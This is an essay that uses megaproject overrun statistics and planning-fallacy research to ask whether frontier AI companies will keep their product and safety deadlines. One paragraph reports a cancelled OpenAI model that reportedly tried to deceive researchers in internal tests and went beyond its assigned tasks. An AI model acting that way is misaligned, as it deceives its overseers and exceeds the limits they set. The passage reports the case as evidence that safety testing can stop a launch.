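# Do megaproject overrun statistics predict delays in frontier AI programs and safety commitments?

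## The outside view and what counts as a delay

Large projects tend to finish later and cost more than their planners expected. Researchers have documented this for railways, tunnels, power plants, software and weapons, and forecasters use the records to correct estimates for new projects. Frontier AI companies now promise to open a data center in a certain quarter, release a model in a certain month, or have a safety measure in place by a certain day. It is unclear whether the older records help predict how well companies will keep to these dates.

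The answer matters most if the dates slip by different amounts. Suppose a company plans to have a powerful new system and its safeguard ready in the same January. If both slip by six months, the safeguard still arrives in time, but if only the safeguard slips, the system runs for six months without it. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. The roadmap's safety goals fall due between December 15, 2026 and July 1, 2027, and the company expects to have accomplished most of them by the time such systems exist, which leaves little room for delay. One large security goal, a long list of fixes against theft and tampering, is due on July 1,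 so it could come after the systems even if nothing slips.

### Two forecasts of one textbook

Writers usually introduce the outside view with a story the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told about himself. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar who has collected much of the data on large projects, retells it in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), drawing on an earlier article by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Kahneman was on a team of academics and teachers writing a new high-school curriculum in Israel. At one meeting, each member wrote down how many more months the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's expert in curriculum development how long similar teams had needed from the same stage.

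The expert answered with some discomfort that about 40% of the other teams had given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also judged the present team to be slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the result.

The forecasts on the slips of paper were inside views, built from the details of the plan at hand. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls that the members extrapolated from the number of chapters they wanted and the time the first two had taken. The expert's second answer was an outside view, built from the outcomes of similar past projects. He had known those outcomes all along, yet his own slip had agreed with everyone else's. The planning fallacy is this tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner, or cost less, than similar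 past projects did.

The story is weak evidence, as Kahneman acknowledges. He calls the near-perfect match between the forecast of "seven to ten years" and the actual eight "surely a fluke", and the expert surveyed only what he happened to remember. The argument for the outside view therefore needs more general support.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) gave an early version of this argument in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but many are possible. With ten independent mishaps at a 5% chance each, at least one will happen about 40% of the time, so a planner can judge every risk correctly and still get the finishing date wrong. They argued that adding a margin for slippage seldom helps enough, because the adjusted estimate stays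 too close to the original. They also observed that planners underestimated even when they were penalized for guessing low, which suggests that wishful thinking is only part of the cause.

A single finishing date would also hide the risk of never finishing. If four teams in ten never finish, as the expert said, then no date, however late, gives a team an 80% chance of being done. A team reaches a 50% chance only toward the end of the seven-to-ten-year range, when five in six of the successful teams had finished.

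### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting makes a procedure out of the outside view. Flyvbjerg describes three steps:

1. Choose a reference class, meaning the set of completed projects whose outcomes will serve as the basis of the forecast. It has to be large enough for statistics and narrow enough for the comparison to make sense.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class.
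3. Place the new project in the distribution.

A study by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), applied these steps to a planned Swiss repository. Of the 200 nuclear projects in its class, half overran their schedules by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 104%. Adding 40% to the planned duration therefore gives a P50 estimate, one with a 50% chance of holding, and adding 104% gives a P80. This assumes that the repository carries the same risk as the projects in the class. A forecaster who thinks otherwise can adjust the figure, but the study advises doing so only on hard evidence, since adjusting without it would bring back the optimism the method is meant to remove.

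The first step, choosing the reference class, takes the most judgment. In Kahneman and Tversky's example of forecasting a new book's sales, the class could be the author's earlier books, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The widest class has the best statistics but may mix books that have little in common, while the author's own books are a natural comparison but may be too few to cover the range of possible outcomes. An AI data center could likewise be grouped with other data centers, with power plants, or with big construction projects of every sort, and the forecast will change with the choice.

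Kahneman and Tversky argued that projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost, which depends on what is peculiar to each project, but easier to compare by percentage overrun, which depends more on how realistic the planning was. Overruns on railway tunnels are relevant to data centers only if some such argument holds. But the same report lists problems for which hardly any relevant record exists, such as predicting when someone will find an effective cure for leukemia. Some AI research goals look more like that than like constructing a building. Flyvbjerg likewise concedes that a suitable reference class is harder to find when the technology is new.

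A reference class can be used to forecast overruns but not to explain them. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) sorts the causes of overruns into delusion, deception and bad luck, but a 50% overrun is recorded as the same number whichever of these caused it.

### Overrun, and the date it starts from

Two formulas do most of the work:

Schedule overrun = (actual duration − planned duration) / planned duration

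Cost overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) / estimated cost

Both costs have to be in constant prices, with inflation taken out. A negative result means the project came in early or under budget. Both formulas also need a baseline, the estimate or date from which the measurement starts, and a project usually has several possible baselines.

Suppose a company announces in January 2023 that a data center will open in 20 months. When construction starts in November 2023, the company has a new plan that allows 25 more months. The data center opens in May 2026. It is correct to say either that it was 100% late, because it took 40 months from the announcement instead of 20, or that it was 20% late, because it took 30 months from the start of construction instead of 25.

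Real projects show gaps just as wide. Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues (2012), in *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects*, tracked cost estimates for Dutch roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Estimates rose by 63.4% on average between the first estimate and the formal decision to build. For the 37 projects with usable data on the later phases, they rose by another 19.7% between that decision and the start of construction. After that, costs came in 4.5% below the latest estimate. Anyone who measured only from the start of construction would conclude that Dutch projects come in slightly under budget. An observer who first learns of a data center from a satellite image of the cleared site also starts measuring late, and may miss most of the slippage.

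The Sydney Opera House had a published budget of 7 million Australian dollars and cost 102 million, which is the source of its famous 1,400% overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote the architect's son, Kim Utzon, who maintains that the published budget was an eighth of the real one, a low figure meant to win political approval, and that the real overrun was about 100%. (Eight times 7 million is 56 million, which would put it nearer 80%.)

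People whose performance is being measured may dispute the baseline. The managers of two sea crossings, the Great Belt link in Denmark and the Øresund link between Denmark and Sweden, objected to the cost overruns calculated in *Megaprojects and Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter, 2003). They wanted to count from a later budget, drawn up after politicians had changed the designs and the managers' own companies had taken charge. The book kept the budget from the time of the decision to build, because that was the information the decision makers had.

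The academics Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui later raised a related objection and preferred to use the budget at contract signing. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging contractors, but the budget at the decision to build is the right one for judging whether the decision-makers were well informed. This seems correct, and it applies to AI too. A government or customer who plans around a company's promise relies on the date the company first gave in public, so the first announcement is their natural baseline. An engineer who wants to know how well the builders are doing would measure delays from groundbreaking.

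The choice of baseline can matter even for a small internal task. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of closed safety goals, includes the first phase of a project on extreme security for the company's research systems. On April 2, 2026, Anthropic set a deadline of May 15 for this phase. On May 5 it moved the deadline to September 30, the day it lists the work as completed. Counting from April 2, the work finished in 181 days instead of the planned 43, which is an overrun of 321% against the April plan but no overrun against the May plan.

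### Four kinds of promise, five outcomes

A frontier AI program is a company's effort to build the data centers, models and research systems at the leading edge of the field. Its public promises come in four kinds, some much easier for outsiders to check than others. Outsiders can readily check whether a data center is drawing power by the stated date and whether a model has been released. Research goals are harder to check. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI said it had met the goal "according to our measurements", and Fortune (2026) also reported that the metrics were the company's own. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

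Safety commitments, the remaining kind, are public promises to take a measure that reduces risk. Some have a deadline and a checkable result, which makes them dated safety goals, but many have neither. Some are also more binding than others. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes how Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy. The company dropped a commitment to pause development under certain conditions, arguing that some promises make sense only if competitors match them. It also introduced the roadmap, whose goals are non-binding. The pause commitment had no due date, so measuring delays would not have shown that it was dropped.

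Five codes cover what can happen to a promise:

| Code | What happened | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The company delivered the promised result by the date it first gave | Zero or negative |
| Late | The company delivered after that date, or the date has passed and the work goes on | Positive |
| Narrowed | The company delivered a smaller or weaker version | Computable, but for a different result |
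| Dropped | The company withdrew the promise | None, because there is no finishing date |
| Unreported | The date passed and the company published no outcome | Unknown |

The codes can overlap. Anthropic's security project was late, and it was also narrowed because the company built its prototype with little attention to the physical security controls in the original plan. The company met a goal on automated attacks against its own safeguards almost three months early, by its own assessment. A third goal, on checking that Claude follows the company's written principles, was due on October 1, 2026. Anthropic did most of it, reported that one set of tests was "not as extensive" in substance as it had intended, and then retired the goal. "Narrowed" fits this goal best, though a stricter grader might disagree.

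Anthropic said it had done those tests, "though not as extensively as we had intended", which leaves open how much was missing. Schedule overrun doesn't measure that kind of shortfall. If a company cuts a promise in half and delivers that half on time, its schedule overrun is zero. Dropped promises also distort the average, because they have no duration to include. In Kahneman's story, an average over the finished textbooks would have left out the 40% of teams that gave up.

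Unreported outcomes can distort a failure rate just as much. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 failed and 320 "disappeared". Finnair's target was one that disappeared. The airline's financial statements did not mention it when 2020 came, and the company had set two new targets for later years, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Excluding the firms whose targets disappeared, the failure rate was 12%. If all of those firms also missed their targets, it was 39%. The true rate is presumably somewhere between, and showing that range requires a separate category for unreported outcomes.

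A missed date is not always bad news. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and canceled it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI dropped its release promise, but the cancellation is also evidence that the company's safety testing could stop a launch. If OpenAI had released the model in October anyway, the promise would have counted as met.

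## Experiments on how people predict their own work

Overrun records don't show whether a forecaster misjudged or lied, but experiments can remove most of the reasons to lie. A student who predicts when she will finish an essay has no contract to win, so if she repeatedly predicts too early a date, she is probably misjudging. Her errors also follow a pattern that outsiders can look for in AI companies' milestones.

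### Thesis dates and worst cases

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) reported five studies of university students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. In the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honors thesis and asked each for three completion dates: a best estimate, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each student handed in the thesis.

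| Forecast | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, a schedule overrun of 64% against their best estimates. That average excludes four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Almost all the students should have met their worst-case dates, but fewer than half did. Those dates were in effect slightly optimistic P50 estimates, meaning dates with a 50% chance of being met.

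Students who predicted later completion dates tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so someone who knew the size of the usual error could have corrected the dates and had a decent forecast. Reference-class forecasting depends on the same idea.

Buehler and colleagues asked 104 students to predict when they would finish one academic task and one personal one. Academic tasks took 10.7 days on average instead of the predicted 5.8, and personal tasks such as fixing a bicycle took 9.2 instead of 5.0. The students had felt 74% sure of their academic dates and met 37% of them. To test whether students were naming dates they merely hoped for or trying to impress the caller, the researchers told some of them that the purpose was to check their accuracy. This made no difference to the bias.

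The students met deadlines that someone else had set more often than they met their own predictions. Of the 62 who had such a deadline for their academic task, 81% met it, but only 39% finished by the date they had predicted. They had expected to finish a week before the deadline and finished about two days before it. By analogy, a date that a customer or regulator enforces may be more reliable than one a company sets for itself.

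Professionals also give time ranges that are too narrow. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a book reviewing the research, describes software professionals who gave 90% ranges for 30 tasks and learned the true time after each one. The true time fell within the range for 64% of the first ten tasks and 81% of the last ten, so feedback reduced their overconfidence but did not eliminate it. In another experiment, separate groups gave 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% ranges, and all the ranges were about equally wide. Planners who say they are "90% confident" may therefore mean little more than "fairly confident".

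### How general the bias is

*Backward planning*, a paper on making such predictions more realistic, summarizes later studies that found the same underestimation in many personal, academic and work tasks. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen are less sure that the bias is general. They searched systematically for studies of time predictions and found about as much overestimation as underestimation. In software development, predictions for small tasks were unbiased or pessimistic, while projects of at least 100 work hours had a median overrun of about 20%.

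Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen deal mainly with hours of work, whereas Buehler and colleagues asked for completion dates. A date can slip even when the estimate of the work is right. In the fourth study by Buehler and colleagues, students had to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Students who predicted without prompting finished it 1.3 days later than they had said. They can't have misjudged an hour's work by more than a day, so they must have misjudged when they would do it. AI companies also promise dates, and a safety team that knows exactly how much work an audit needs can still deliver it late if its engineers work on a product launch all month.

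Another explanation, from Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, is that people in a laboratory complete every task they are given, while outside it they tend to start the projects that look quick. If a pessimistic forecast stops a project from starting, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. Even if planners made no error on average, the projects that went ahead would be mostly those with optimistic forecasts.

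### Remembering past delays

People usually know that they have been late before. To find out how they use this knowledge, Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the work, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 1% were about past problems. When the researchers asked, most could describe an earlier project that had run late. But they tended to blame their own lateness on temporary causes specific to that project, and did so more than when they explained a friend's lateness.

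The tutorial study tested whether reminding students of their past habits helps them predict when they will finish. One group predicted as usual. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they normally finished. A third group also recalled this, then worked out the date they would finish if they kept to that habit and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen.

Recall alone reduced the bias only slightly, from 1.3 days too optimistic in the unprompted group to one day in the second group. In the third group, the bias was only 0.1 days, but the typical size of the error, whether early or late, was still about two days, as in the other groups. The exercise had added enough pessimistic errors to balance the optimistic ones. Applying the outside view to AI milestones should similarly make forecasts less biased on average, but it may not improve the forecast for any particular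 date.

Repeated feedback doesn't reliably help either. In an unpublished study, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked students to predict their time on a Sudoku puzzle each day for a week. One student predicted 16 minutes, took 27, and predicted 16 again the next day. When he finished in 15 minutes one day, he cut his next prediction to 13. Many of the students seemed to expect to match or beat their best previous time.

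### Rewards for speed, and tasks with many parts

*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* concludes from existing experiments that paying people to finish fast worsens the bias, while paying them to predict accurately reduces it. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which people folded paper figures. Those who could earn a reward for being among the fastest predicted shorter times than the others but took about as long. However, in another experiment, people who could earn up to four dollars for a close prediction guessed too high and were less accurate than people who received nothing. Companies racing to release a model first have incentives closer to those of the paper folders who were rewarded for speed.

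People generally predict that a task will take longer when they break it into parts, even if their estimate was already high enough. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that people expected formatting a document to take 8.5 minutes, but about 13 when researchers reminded them of steps such as adding italics and special characters. Teams underestimated the time by 10% on average on software projects where they used checklists, and by 38% on projects where they didn't. But for office tasks that people already overestimated, splitting up the work made the predictions worse. A detailed roadmap also doesn't guarantee realistic dates, since people who specify when, where and how they will do something can become more optimistic about when they will finish, perhaps because they picture everything going to plan.

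It is hard to establish whether larger tasks overrun by a larger percentage, because the result can depend on how researchers measure size. Suppose ten people do the same 100-hour job and a few take longer because of bad luck. If a researcher measures size by the hours spent, the unlucky ones seem to have had larger tasks as well as larger overruns. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found this problem when they compared 13 studies. All seven that measured size by actual time or cost showed greater underestimation of larger tasks, while those that used the original estimate showed little or no such pattern.

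Experimenters can avoid the problem by setting the task's size themselves, for instance by giving people taller or shorter stacks of paper to count. In such experiments, people are more optimistic about larger tasks, but the tasks are tiny. The studies by Buehler and colleagues don't show this effect in percentage terms, since the theses overran by 64% and the everyday tasks by about 84%.

### Forecasts by outsiders

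In their last study, Buehler and colleagues showed 123 new students the deadline and prediction of someone who had done the tutorial, along with that person's plans, past record or both. The people doing the tutorial had predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days. They were no more accurate overall, because they overestimated by 1.7 days while the people doing the tutorial had underestimated by 1.3. Even observers who saw only the plans predicted 8 days.

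The observers overestimated how long the students would take, partly because the students' past record was misleading. The students said they normally finished about a day before a deadline, but this time they finished roughly three to five days before it. Buehler and colleagues note that the error should reverse when people do worse than their record. *Planning Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advises readers to ask an experienced outsider how long similar projects took, and to accept the answer even if it "sounds hideously long". But an outsider who expects an AI company to slip as badly as it did last year could be wrong in either direction.

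Outsiders can also be more optimistic than the people doing the work, particularly about teams. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which teams of two and four built a Lego model and predicted their total working time. The pairs took 55% longer than they had predicted, and the teams of four took 75% longer. Compared with outside judges' predictions, the pairs took 45% longer and the teams of four took 140% longer. The judges seem to have considered the benefits of cooperation but overlooked the time needed to coordinate. An AI company has far more people to coordinate than a Lego team, so outsiders' pessimism about students working alone may not carry over to AI companies.

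Outsiders seem better at judging how uncertain a forecast is. Software developers were strongly overconfident about the accuracy of their own predictions, but other developers who had seen how one of these developers did on three tasks gave highly accurate probabilities for that person's next two tasks.

### Developers using AI tools

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, most of them an hour or two long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to an update by METR (2026). After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

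They were judging the effect of a tool rather than a finishing date, so this isn't quite the planning fallacy. But it shows that skilled people can misjudge familiar work even after doing it. Outside experts were even more optimistic, with those in economics forecasting savings of 39% and those in machine learning 38%.

The slowdown is probably out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up, because some developers refused to work without AI and 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Developers who expect AI to save them time may well be right by now. Their forecasts also give some indication of which tasks AI speeds up most. *Assessing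 heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial saving.

It is still hard to learn from surveys how much time AI saves. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Anthropic has run similar surveys of its employees, some with fewer than 20 people. If a company declares a research goal met based on such answers, outsiders have reason to ask for measured output as well.

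### Signs to look for in company milestones

If planners at AI companies misjudge their work as these people did, their milestones should show some of the following signs:

- **Optimism about their own work.** Companies deliver after the first announced date much more often than before it. The experiments support this well for dates, less well for hours of work.
- **Overconfident worst cases.** Companies often miss even the dates they describe as the latest possible or nearly certain. Students and professionals both made this error.
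- **Error that survives knowledge of past delays.** A company blames a delay on a one-off cause, then sets a new date that is also too early. The evidence is good, but a company that deliberately plans from its own record might avoid the error.
- **Larger error for long tasks with many parts.** The percentage overrun rises with the planned length of the project. It has to be the planned length, because sorting by actual length would produce the pattern by itself. This sign has the weakest support.

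Most of the experiments differ greatly from a frontier AI program, because the tasks took minutes, days or weeks and individuals did most of them. Organizations have managers and reviews that might catch errors, but group discussion has mixed effects. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that it made students more optimistic and software professionals more realistic.

The students also gave their dates only to the researchers, whereas investors, customers and rivals all hear a company's dates. A company could therefore announce an early date to influence them, which would be strategic misrepresentation, and an outsider who sees only the announcement can't easily tell that from an honest mistake. Knowing what dates the company's engineers gave one another in private would help.

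## Databases of completed infrastructure, IT and defense projects

Records show that many completed projects at large organizations finished close to plan, at least on cost, as we would expect if managers and reviewers caught the planning errors that students make with their essays. But a minority overran by so much that they dominate the averages. The records contain much less about dates, which forecasters of AI milestones need.

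### Cost overruns by project type

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have collected data on more than 16,000 projects. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the costs of 11,011 of them across 23 types. It adjusts the costs for inflation and measures them from the final investment decision, when the owner commits to build, until the project goes live. The table lists 13 of the types, and its last column gives the share of projects with a cost overrun above 50%.

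| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | Share above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Defense | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
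| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Some of these rows are based on very few projects. The 2% for solar power represents one project out of 41, while IT makes up almost half of the database. The table has no row for data centers, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues would like to add one.

Average overruns can also mislead about the typical project. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2024) reports that 61% of solar power projects finished on or under budget, compared with 59% of IT projects, 3% of nuclear power projects and none of the Olympics. An IT project is therefore about as likely as a solar project to stay within budget, even though the average overrun is 73% for IT and 1% for solar.

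A better-known figure, from a book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, is that 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. In the 2026 comparison, 5,596 of the 11,011 projects, or 51%, cost more than their estimates. If both figures describe similar projects, about 40% of projects stayed within budget but finished late. The projects may differ, though, because fewer have usable schedule data.

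Hurley, writing for Boston University, describes a study by another team, led by Benjamin Sovacool, of 662 energy projects in 83 countries. The average project cost 40% more than planned and took almost two years longer. Nuclear plants overran their budgets by 102.5% on average, not far from Flyvbjerg's 120%, and solar farms and transmission lines had the best records. The two teams probably share some public records on old reactors, so the study isn't a fully independent check, but it supports the ranking of project types.

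The evidence on whether larger projects overrun more is mixed. In the Boston study, power projects with a capacity above 1,561 megawatts had a significantly higher risk of cost escalation, which is relevant to AI companies planning data centers on that scale. However, in Flyvbjerg's IT data, projects with small and large budgets did not differ significantly in extreme overruns.

### How a few projects dominate the IT average

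In Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book, 18% of IT projects overran by more than 50%, and the average overrun in that group was 447%. The group alone therefore contributes 0.18 × 447 = 80 percentage points to the average for all IT projects. The whole average is only 73%, so the other 82% of projects must have come in about 9% under budget. (The figures come from different editions of the database, so this is approximate.)

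An older, smaller sample shows the same pattern. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) found an average cost overrun of 27% among 1,471 IT projects. One project in six overran by 200% on average, and those projects account for 33 percentage points of overrun, again more than the whole average.

IT cost overruns have a fat tail, so the average depends on which extreme projects are in the sample. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median project cost about as much as planned, but projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average. The most extreme case was a small software job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. That job adds about 6 percentage points to the average overrun. In a sample of 50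 projects, it would have added about 560.

Larger samples are more likely to contain extreme overruns, so the average tends to rise as researchers collect more data. The average IT overrun was 27% in the 2011 sample and 80% in the 2022 sample, which had three times as many projects. The mix of projects also changed, so extreme overruns may not explain the whole increase. The median and the chance of a large overrun are more useful to a forecaster than the average.

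The 2022 study fits a power law to the projects that cost at least twice their estimates:

Share costing more than *x* times the estimate = (*x* / 2)^−1.3

According to this formula, 41% of the projects that doubled in cost also quadrupled, 16% cost more than eight times the estimate, and 5% cost more than twenty times. If overruns followed a normal distribution, the share would fall far faster with each doubling. (The study gives the exponent as 2.3 because it describes the density of projects at each overrun, where the exponent is larger by one.)

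The exponent also determines whether averages are useful. Above 2, both the average and the variance settle as the sample grows. Between 1 and 2, the average settles slowly and the variance never does. At 1 or below, even the average keeps growing, which statisticians call an infinite mean. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, conclude that IT is the only one of the 23 types with an infinite mean.

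The 2022 data don't fully support that conclusion, because the exponent depends on which projects count as the tail. It is 2.2 for all projects that went over budget, 1.3 for those that at least doubled in cost, and below 1 for some cutoffs above seven times the estimate. The claim also can't be literally true, since owners run out of money or cancel the project. Even so, at any of the lower exponents, a forecaster who has seen a few dozen IT projects has probably not seen how bad an overrun can get.

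Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns occur because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. They simulated 5,000 projects with 300 components each. About half of the components had no connections, while one had links to 75 others. In each run, a random component went over budget, and its overrun spread to every component that depended on it directly or indirectly. The totals roughly followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism could produce extreme overruns, but the researchers built in the highly connected components and passed each overrun on at full size, so they assumed much of what produces the extreme overruns in the simulation. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the mechanism on real projects.

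### Why solar farms do well and nuclear plants do badly

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the ranking of project types to modularity. A module is a unit whose parts depend heavily on one another but only weakly on anything outside it. A solar farm consists of arrays of panels, which consist of cells, and the units at each level are nearly identical. A fault in one panel stays in that panel, and a crew that has installed a thousand panels knows how long the next thousand will take. Most nuclear plants are designed for one site, so builders keep meeting new problems, and a mistake in one system can force changes in others.

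Projects in the "modular natives" group (solar power, wind power, transmission lines and pipelines) overran by 12% on average, compared with 54% for the other 19 project types. Overruns exceeded 50% in 8% of the modular projects and 19% of the rest.

The test is weaker than it appears. There is no standard measure of modularity, so the researchers took the four project types with the smallest average overruns and argued that these were the modular ones. Any four types chosen that way would have smaller average overruns than the other 19. Pipelines also make up 71% of the modular group, and their record is almost identical to that of roads, which are in the other group. IT projects make up more than half of the other group. Without them, its average overrun falls from 54% to about 33%, though the share of projects with overruns above 50% stays at 19%.

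Solar farms may also do well because they need little tunneling. In a review for the Australian state of Victoria, 82% of the rail tunnels went over budget. Solar farms may also take less time to build, which leaves less time for something to go wrong. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013), a study of 1,355 public-sector IT projects, found that each extra year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk. Falling panel prices could help too, because a developer who budgets at today's price may pay less when the panels arrive.

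Still, modularity is plausibly part of the explanation. The 2024 Olympics study includes ten battery-storage projects, a type that wasn't among the four in the test. Their average overrun was 6%, and none overran by more than 50%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also describe data centers as inherently modular, but don't have data on them yet.

### Schedule overruns

The best comparison of delays by project type comes from an inquiry into Muskrat Falls, a hydroelectric project in Canada. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019) measures schedules from the decision to build until the start of operations.

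| Project type | Mean schedule overrun | Share late |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 0% | 22% |
| Transmission lines | 8% | 12% |
| Roads | 20% | 71% |
| Tunnels | 22% | 50% |
| Wind power | 22% | 64% |
| Bridges | 23% | 74% |
| Coal, oil and gas power | 36% | 76% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 42% | 80% |
| Rail | 48% | 80% |
| Nuclear power | 65% | 93% |

Cost overruns are a poor substitute for these schedule figures. In the same report, the average cost overrun was about twice the average schedule overrun for dams and nuclear plants, but wind farms overran their schedules by more than their budgets. About 10% of the dams were outliers on cost and 6% on schedule, but only 2% were outliers on both. For nuclear projects, the correlation between cost and schedule overruns was 0.39.

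Extreme delays are also less common than extreme cost overruns. The worst dam cost 52 times its estimate, but no dam took much more than five times as long as planned. Half of the nuclear projects in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* overran their schedules by more than 40%, one in ten by more than 145%, and one in twenty by more than 163%. For cost, one in twenty overran by more than 427%. Schedules have less room for extreme overruns, since a three-year project that overran its schedule as badly as the $1,500 software job overran its budget would take more than 800 years.

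The IT data show a similar pattern. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had schedules for only 962 of their projects. They fitted a power law to the delays, with an exponent of 2.3 in the formula above, compared with 1.3 for costs. On that curve, about a quarter of the projects that ran more than 8% late took over twice as long as planned, and about one in ten took over three times as long. Because the exponent is above 2, the average delay is a usable statistic, unlike the average cost overrun. Budzier and Flyvbjerg put the average delay at 24% for public-sector IT projects, even though the typical project in their sample had no cost overrun. In the 2011 sample, the one in six projects with extreme cost overruns ran almost 70% late.

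The *International Major Infrastructure Projects Benchmarking Review* (2021), which the Boston Consulting Group prepared for the Victorian Government, reports much lower figures for 379 large projects in 14 countries. About a third of the transport projects were late, and the average schedule overrun across all the transport projects was 12%. Among hospitals, schools and prisons, 30% were late and the average overrun was 9%.

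The review's definition of "late" explains part of the difference. A project counted as late only if it finished more than six months after the original date, or in a later year if the government had named only a year. A railway due in March that opened in August counted as on time, as would an AI model released five months late. But the review measured from the first public commitment, which should make delays look longer than measuring from the decision to build. The consultants also dropped 187 of 566 completed projects because too little information was public. It is unclear which of these choices matters most, so a forecast for roads or railways should allow for average delays from about 10% to 50%.

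Published schedule data are sparse or missing for many other project types. The Muskrat Falls report had too few schedules from oil, gas and mining projects to analyze, and it didn't cover IT or defense. The 2026 comparison of 23 project types reports only costs, although the researchers also collected schedules. Reference-class forecasting needs full distributions, like the nuclear one, but averages are easier to find.

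### Weapons programs

Defense programs resemble AI research more than roads do in that they often depend on technology that doesn't work yet. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's costliest programs every year. According to its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technologies quickly and within budget, and the average time to deliver a capability has risen to over 12 years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (December 3, 2026) also gives an average of 12 years.

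The 12-year figure is the average total time a program takes, although the headline of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) treats it as a delay. We can't calculate a schedule overrun from this average without the planned durations, since a 12-year program is 20% late if the plan was ten years and 100% late if it was six. GAO does blame "overly optimistic time frames" for delays that persisted across the 104 programs it examined.

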